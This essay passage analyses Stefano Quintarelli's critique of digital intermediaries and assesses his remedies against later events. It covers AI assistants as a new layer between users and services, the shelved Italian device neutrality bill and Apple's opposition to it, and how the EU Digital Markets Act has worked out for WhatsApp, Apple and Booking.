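Quintarelli is still sceptical about self-driving cars. In the preface to Paoletti's book, he calls full autonomy a mirage that keeps moving away and notes that Elon Musk has been promising it for "next year" since 2014. He describes robotaxis as "taxi-drones" because a remote operator takes control when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle. He adds that China was among the first countries to regulate this new occupation and limits each operator to three vehicles at a time.

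Whether he was right depends on what counts as complete autonomy. No company offers a car that can drive itself on any road in any weather. But in the spring of 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in American cities. Waymo says its remote staff respond to its cars' requests for help but do not steer them. "Drone" is therefore a poor description of that service, and anyone who expected taxis to still need a driver on board would have been wrong.

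The distinction between a robotaxi and a taxi-drone matters less for employment than Quintarelli suggests. Under the Chinese limit, 34 operators could look after 100 vehicles that would otherwise need 100 drivers on each shift. About two-thirds of the driving jobs would disappear even though none of the cars was fully autonomous.

Driverless taxis also change the conflict he described. Uber takes a commission from drivers who pay for their own cars, so it fits his picture of an intermediary squeezing small businesses. A company with its own robotaxi fleet has no such drivers, but it has to buy and maintain the cars, which brings it closer to an ordinary capitalist firm. It also controls a great deal of information because, as Quintarelli points out, the vehicles carry cameras, microphones and other sensors recording what happens inside and around them. He asks how Europeans would feel if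 the fleets were Chinese.

### Assistants that book the room

Quintarelli does not apply his theory of intermediaries to AI assistants in the 2025 preface. Within the Nexa circle, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues have come closest to doing so, in *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (2026). The group includes De Martin, whose objection opened the 2018 debate, and two employees of the telephone company TIM. They trace how successive layers have come between people and what they look for online, starting with the system that translates website names into network addresses and continuing with search engines, social networks and "super apps", which combine many services in one.

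Rondina and colleagues consider AI a new kind of layer for two reasons. A search engine gives the user a list of links, whereas a chatbot generates an answer that the user may accept without visiting any source. The most advanced systems, called agents, can also act on other companies' websites for the user, for example by booking or buying something. They acknowledge that most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots and search tools that summarise web pages, because agents are still in early deployment. They also chose to focus on harms, and offer their cases as proof that the harms occur, without measuring how common they are.

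In their slides, Rondina and colleagues point to falling traffic at Wikipedia and at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. AI developers trained their systems on text from these sites, and the systems now compete with the sites for readers. Rondina and colleagues conclude that the link between creating content and earning money from it has broken. This describes newspapers better than Wikipedia, whose volunteers were never paid, though Wikipedia does need visitors who may become editors or donors.

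If a traveller asks an AI assistant to find and reserve a room in Turin, Booking could itself become one of the intermediated, losing direct contact with the traveller and depending on the assistant to choose its site. The hotel might gain if the assistant booked with it directly and charged no commission. An assistant can also compare dozens of websites in seconds, which weakens an intermediary that relies on people's reluctance to search. But the traveller won't see a hotel that the assistant leaves out of its answer, whereas even a hotel in eighth place on Booking's list is visible. If the assistant's owner accepted payment for recommendations, the hotelier might end up paying that owner instead of Booking.

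Much would depend on how many companies offered good assistants. Rondina and colleagues note that high entry costs have left the field mainly to the technology giants, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, the main newcomers they name, depend heavily on money from those giants. Anthropic and Google have published open protocols for connecting agents to websites and to each other. Like the shared rules behind email, these could let a small company's assistant deal with the same hotels as a large one's.

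An assistant that makes purchases also needs to act in its user's name. In June 2018 Quintarelli told the Nexa list that people would eventually "live in a computer", with their data and software running anywhere, and that identity would be the ultimate competitive asset. He wanted users to control their own identities. A traveller may visit a booking site twice a year, but an assistant with access to her calendar, payment card and accounts could make most of her purchases. If she switched to another assistant, she would have to set up that access again.

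## The remedies, and what has become of them

Western societies answered the industrial revolution with new laws and institutions. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, and the US Congress passed its first antitrust law in 1890. Quintarelli ends his *Il Foglio* essay by recommending a similar response to the digital revolution. In Juan Carlos De Martin's 2018 thread, Quintarelli quoted the measures he had in mind: new forms of taxation, changes to welfare, rights for employees and independent workers, public checks that protect consumers and, above all, more competition through contestability and interoperability.

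Bonini's summary of the book's closing proposals matches this list almost item for item. He reports that Quintarelli wants the European institutions to find a middle way between the anarcho-capitalism of Silicon Valley, where companies largely write their own rules, and the Chinese model, where the state directs the industry.

Quintarelli worked out the competition remedies in far more detail than the others. The essay's closing passage gives no tax rates and does not specify which rights a freelance courier should have. Other people's proposals give an idea of what a tax could do. Attardi (2021), in *How to destroy surveillance capitalism*, told the Nexa list that the economist Paul Romer wants steeply progressive taxes on companies that depend on advertising. Suppose such a tax took 20% of revenue above 10 billion euros. A company with revenue of 50 billion would pay 8 billion, while five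 companies with 10 billion each would pay nothing, so the owners would have a reason to split the company themselves. Attardi also mentioned Thomas Piketty's idea of dividing the big technology companies' taxes among countries by population, which would make a head office in Luxembourg much less useful.

### How interoperability would end lock-in

The mother from the earlier example stays on a closed messaging app because the other parents in her daughter's class use it. If there are 24 of them, a competitor has to persuade all 25 people to switch at once, and each parent also belongs to other groups.

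If the law obliges the dominant app to exchange messages with its rivals, the companies first need a common message format and encryption method, and a way to find out which service each person uses. The mother can then install a new app and still write to the other 24 parents, so the competitor only has to convince her. The dominant company risks losing users one at a time whenever it adds advertising or worsens its terms. That risk may improve its behaviour even if most people never switch.

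Marco Fioretti, who had argued for personal clouds on the list, distinguished this from data portability, the right to take one's contacts and photos elsewhere. He thought portability was a con if it only let people move their data from one walled garden to another. The mother could take her list of parents to the new app but still could not write to them from there.

In March 2019 Elizabeth Warren, then a US presidential candidate, proposed breaking up the largest technology companies. Bonini reports that Quintarelli does not believe in such drastic options. The mechanism above suggests a good reason. Warren wanted to undo Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, but an independent WhatsApp would still have had all its users, and the mother would have been just as stuck. In October 2021 Quintarelli again proposed interoperability on the list. Marco Fioretti (2021) agreed that serious interoperability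 would be enough to neutralise Facebook, and called it ridiculous to waste time on antitrust.

That goes too far, because Warren also wanted to stop companies like Amazon from selling their own products on marketplaces they run, and a common message format doesn't help an independent merchant who competes with Amazon there. Interoperability also helps a hotel on Booking less than it helps a WhatsApp user, because the hotel needs to reach travellers who start their search on Booking, and its reviews stay there if it leaves.

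### The device neutrality bill

Quintarelli had already tried to make one part of the programme law. In July 2014 he and 22 other deputies tabled a bill, *Disposizioni in materia di fornitura dei servizi della rete internet* (Quintarelli, Coppola and colleagues, 2014). Part of it dealt with net neutrality, which forbids telephone companies to slow down or block particular services. Article 4 extended the idea to devices.

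A Senate research note, Andreuccioli and Di Felice (2017), *A.S. 2484 Disposizioni in materia di fornitura dei servizi della rete internet*, sets out what the article required. Users would have the right to find lawful software, content and services of their choice online, use them on fair terms, and uninstall software they did not want. Platform operators could not restrict these rights through contracts, technology, prices or the design of the device. An English translation by the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, includes an exception for software that the law requires or that is essential to the device's operation or security.

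Quintarelli and a co-author explained in Boing Boing (2017) that the bill would apply to a closed app store only if the store also discriminated without a technical reason. If Apple kept out an app that could run well on an iPhone, the user could complain to the Italian competition authority, which would treat the complaint as a consumer protection case and decide it within months.

Quintarelli wanted to avoid the length of ordinary antitrust proceedings. In Blitz Quotidiano's *Legge anti iPhone, slitta il voto al Senato. Ecco perché*, he pointed out that the case against Google then in the news had lasted eight years. The fines under his bill would be at most one five-hundredth of the 2.42 billion euros the Commission had just fined Google, or about 4.8 million euros. He added that a company could close a case by promising to stop the practice.

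The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in July 2016, unanimously according to both Blitz Quotidiano and the Hermes Center. The Senate's communications committee approved it without changes on 10 May 2017. The full Senate was due to vote that June, but it postponed the vote and never held it.

### Apple and the other opponents

Quintarelli blames lobbying. He told the Nexa list that Apple's chief lobbyist had met him at the company's Brussels office and suggested that he withdraw the bill. The lobbyist argued, among other things, that a single state could not impose its rules on a company of that size. A press campaign then warned that Italians might no longer be able to buy iPhones. Quintarelli thought this was nonsense, because no company would give up a market worth billions over a rule whose effects lie far in the future. Even a contact inside Apple called the press's reading of the bill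 "ridiculous", according to AppleInsider's *Proposed Italian consumer protection law unlikely to have any effect*.

The Hermes Center alleges that an Apple lobbyist visited Rome in the week of 21 June 2017 and that the government, which had supported the bill, turned against it within two days. It also notes that Apple neither attended the public hearings nor filed a written position. The timing of the alleged visit, just before a vote, suggests but does not prove that the lobbyist changed the outcome, and the Hermes Center was campaigning for the bill.

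Others besides Apple objected. The Senate's list of amendments contains four proposals to delete Article 4, from senators of the right, centre and left. Headlines on the news site Key4biz from September 2017 show the telecoms association Asstel and the industry body Confindustria Digitale opposing national rules. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, also considered national rules insufficient for digital markets. The government meanwhile sent the bill to Brussels for review as a technical regulation, and parliament was dissolved before the comment period ended.

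The bill also had influential supporters. BEUC's *Provisions of internet services for competition protection and free access for users* (2017), a letter from the European consumer organisation, called the bill's safeguards adequate. Google, Microsoft and Booking all spoke favourably of it at the hearings. Booking is Quintarelli's main example of an intermediary that squeezes businesses, but it reaches many travellers through an app on Apple's phones, so in that market it depends on an intermediary itself.

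Sassano (2017) made a more technical criticism in the slides *DDL Quintarelli*, judging Article 4 right in principle but weak. Sassano points to the exception for software essential to security, which a manufacturer could use to keep many of its own apps on the phone. The authority would then have to settle a technical argument in a procedure meant to be quick.

### "More market"

Giacomo Tesio, the programmer who had questioned Quintarelli on encryption, objected to the whole approach in the 2018 thread. Quintarelli had called for "more market" in the newspaper version of the essay, and Tesio thought this naive because many people take the phrase to mean fewer rules, or rules that suit the companies. Quintarelli replied that he meant more competition and contestability, with more rules to spread control of information and limit harm to third parties. Politically active friends in the United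 States had misunderstood him in the same way, so he referred to interventions in favour of the market in the longer version.

This answers the complaint about the wording but not Tesio's historical argument. Tesio pointed out that early industrialists needed to attract workers to the cities and turn them into customers, and that the state was far stronger than the companies on its territory, so companies had to accept policies in the general interest. In his view, life improved despite "more market" rather than because of it. Quintarelli's list partly supports Tesio, because workers won many of their rights and much of the welfare state through strikes and elections, often against employers who appealed to the free market.

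Quintarelli did not accept that states had become too weak. He said that when one country introduces a good rule, others follow, as with antitrust law, the right to strike and paid holidays. South Korea, he said, had adopted a similar law on devices, and people there could still buy iPhones. States also control payment systems almost completely, so they could put pressure on foreign companies if they chose to. Tesio asked why they did not choose to, and the thread ends without an answer. The fate of the Italian bill suggests that this unwillingness is the weak point in Quintarelli's argument.

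Events since then have partly supported Quintarelli. Jiravuttipong (2026), in *The Global Race to Rein in Big Tech*, traces the rapid spread of digital competition rules through Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. But Jiravuttipong finds that these countries draw on the model of the EU's law, which covers a market of about 450 million people. Fewer countries might have imitated a rule from a single medium-sized country.

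### Data and public platforms

When Attardi described compulsory interoperability as a relatively new idea in a 2021 message, Quintarelli replied only "wow! che novita!" ("wow, what a novelty!"). Giacomo Tesio (2021) answered that interoperability was an inadequate solution to a misunderstood problem. He considered Gmail an enormous hole in the security of democracies, even though it exchanges messages with almost every other email service. He wanted Europe to allow only software that transmits the minimum of data, and to limit how much data a company may accumulate and how many users it may serve.

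Guido Vetere, another subscriber, thought a cap on users would amount to closing the successful social networks. He also saw a limit to interoperability. Someone who moved from Facebook to Mastodon, an open network run by many independent operators, would still receive only the Facebook posts that Facebook chose to pass on, and Facebook would still profile whatever they sent back. He favoured funding attractive decentralised services instead.

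Quintarelli did not reply to either of them in the thread. In 2018 he had said he wanted people to manage their own data, under certain rules, instead of making all data public. This is compatible with Tesio's demand for less collection, but not with his limits on size. Tesio is right that a user's freedom to leave does not protect the data of those who stay. A cap on users is harder to defend, since anyone who arrives after a service reaches its limit would have to go elsewhere, even if that service were better and more private.

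Bonini supports interoperability but doubts that it is enough. A country can have several competing social networks that all make money by provoking their users. He writes that the health of a democracy depends on more than the health of its markets, and asks for rules that help public and civic platforms develop without a profit motive. Interoperability could help these platforms too, since a city's own messaging service would probably attract few residents if they could write only to each other.

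### The Digital Markets Act

Quintarelli predicted in June 2018 that device neutrality would take five to ten years. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) entered into force in November 2022. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Union*, its main duties applied to the first gatekeepers from 7 March 2024, a little under six years after his prediction. Gatekeepers are large platforms the Commission has designated under the Act, usually because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and many business customers.

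Like his bill, the law requires gatekeepers to let users install apps and app stores from other sources and remove pre-installed apps that are not essential to the device. FSFE's *Digital Markets Act*, a page by a European free software association, describes the law as introducing device neutrality into EU legislation. Unlike the bill, the law applies only to very large companies and imposes duties before anyone complains. Its maximum fine is also much higher, at 10% of worldwide turnover for a first offence.

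In the blog post *Italy set to pull ahead of Brussels on online platform regulation*, Quintarelli (2022) called his idea a cornerstone of the DMA and wrote that he had taken it to Brussels after the Senate shelved the bill. The post reproduces a 2015 news report that he was meeting Commission officials, so they had at least heard of the bill. This does not show that the bill led to the DMA, let alone that the 2019 book did. The messaging rule has a different documented origin. In an interview with Competition Wave (2026), a former member of the European Parliament recalled tabling an amendment on interoperability for messaging and social networks. The negotiators expanded the messaging part into Article 7.

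### One small partner for WhatsApp

Article 7 gives WhatsApp three months to connect a rival that requests basic messaging, as VareseNews (2024) explained shortly before the duties began. Group chats and video calls have longer deadlines. WhatsApp opened group chats to other services only in December 2026. Telecompaper's *WhatsApp opens group chats to people on other messaging apps* (2026) names Balsio, formerly BirdyChat, as the first app to support them. Stan's *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* (2026) describes Balsio as small and the only such app so far.

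The mother in the example needs group chats, because the parents discuss school trips in one. She can now leave WhatsApp and stay in the class group, provided that she switches to Balsio. It is too early to judge the effect on groups, but the lack of partners is a bad sign for the theory. The law has removed a barrier to competition, but it has not given many competitors a reason to connect to WhatsApp. A small company must build and maintain the connection, and an app that attracts people by promising privacy may not want Meta to learn whom its users write to. Most people can also keep two free apps on the same phone, so they have little reason to demand a connection.

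### Apple's fees

Apple has resisted the DMA for longer and with more success than Quintarelli might have hoped. In January 2024 it agreed to allow other app stores in the EU, but introduced a fee of 0.50 euros for each first annual installation above a million. A free app with three million such installations could owe Apple a million euros a year even if it earned nothing. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes a pattern in which each concession came with new terms that helped the company keep its position. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros for restricting how developers could tell users about offers elsewhere.

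In July 2026 Apple lost its court challenge to applying the DMA to its operating system and App Store (Digital Journal, *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules*, 2026). The following month it announced that it would drop the installation fee, a move that Stanciuc's *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (2026) presents as a way to settle the dispute. The table applies the new standard rates, in force since 1 October, to an app with digital sales of 10 million euros.

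| How the app sells | Apple's commission | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, Apple's payment system | 26% | €2.6 million |
| App Store, another payment system | 20% | €2.0 million |
| App Store, link to an outside shop | 15% | €1.5 million |
| Outside the App Store | 5% | €0.5 million |

A developer who leaves the App Store now saves up to 2.1 million euros, which gives rival stores a way to attract developers. But Apple still reviews apps it does not distribute and collects a commission on their sales. This limited progress took more than two years of dispute and a fine about a hundred times larger than the maximum under Quintarelli's bill. An Italian authority with the power to impose fines of a few million euros would probably have achieved much less.

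The DMA also tested the old warning that iPhones would disappear from Italy. Apple still sells them there, as Quintarelli expected, but in 2025 it put milder pressure on governments by delaying features in the EU, including live translation through its earphones and the display of an iPhone's screen on a Mac. Apple blamed the duty to make such features work with other companies' products, which it said endangered users' privacy (Fortune, 2025). The Commission had spelled out that duty in two decisions of March 2025 (QuotidianoPiù, 2025), and it later refused Apple's request to drop more than half of the obligations (Crofts, 2025).

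Formal compliance may still change little. EsadeGeo's *Implementing the Digital Markets Act* (2026) warns that new app store terms do not necessarily give competitors better access to the market. In November 2026, more than two and a half years after Apple's duties began, Mozilla, Shopify and others asked the Commission to enforce the law against Apple's rules for browser engines, the software that turns a web page's code into what the user sees (Levytam, *Coalition Urges EU Action on Apple's iOS Browser Rules*, 2026). The Commission's own report on the law nevertheless brought no change of course, which frustrated Apple's compliance chief, quoted in Heise's *Data protection & innovation "endangered"*.

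### Booking and the chatbots

The Commission designated Booking as a gatekeeper in May 2024, and since that November the DMA has barred Booking from stopping hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. On Quintarelli's figures, a hotelier keeps 76 euros of a 100-euro room sold through Booking. If the hotel charges 90 euros on its own website, the guest saves 10 euros and the hotelier earns 14 more. But the DMA does not cap Booking's commission, and the guest still has to find the hotel's website. The ban fits the conflict Quintarelli describes better than interoperability does, because it lets businesses compete with the intermediary while still using it.

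The DMA also addresses part of Tesio's objection. Gatekeepers may not combine a person's data from different services without consent, and in April 2025 the Commission fined Meta 200 million euros for making users choose between accepting this and paying. But the rule does not limit how many people a company may serve, and users who consent can still give Meta as much data as before.

For AI services, the EU has so far turned to antitrust law, which is older than the DMA. The DMA's list of services includes virtual assistants but does not mention chatbots or AI models by name. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp within five working days, while the Commission completed an antitrust investigation. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that this was the first such interim order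 since 2019 and that Meta called it regulatory overreach and planned to appeal. Quintarelli and Fioretti had treated interoperability as an alternative to slow antitrust cases. The Commission used an antitrust case to order a form of interoperability, with a deadline far shorter than the three months the DMA allows for connecting a rival messaging app.
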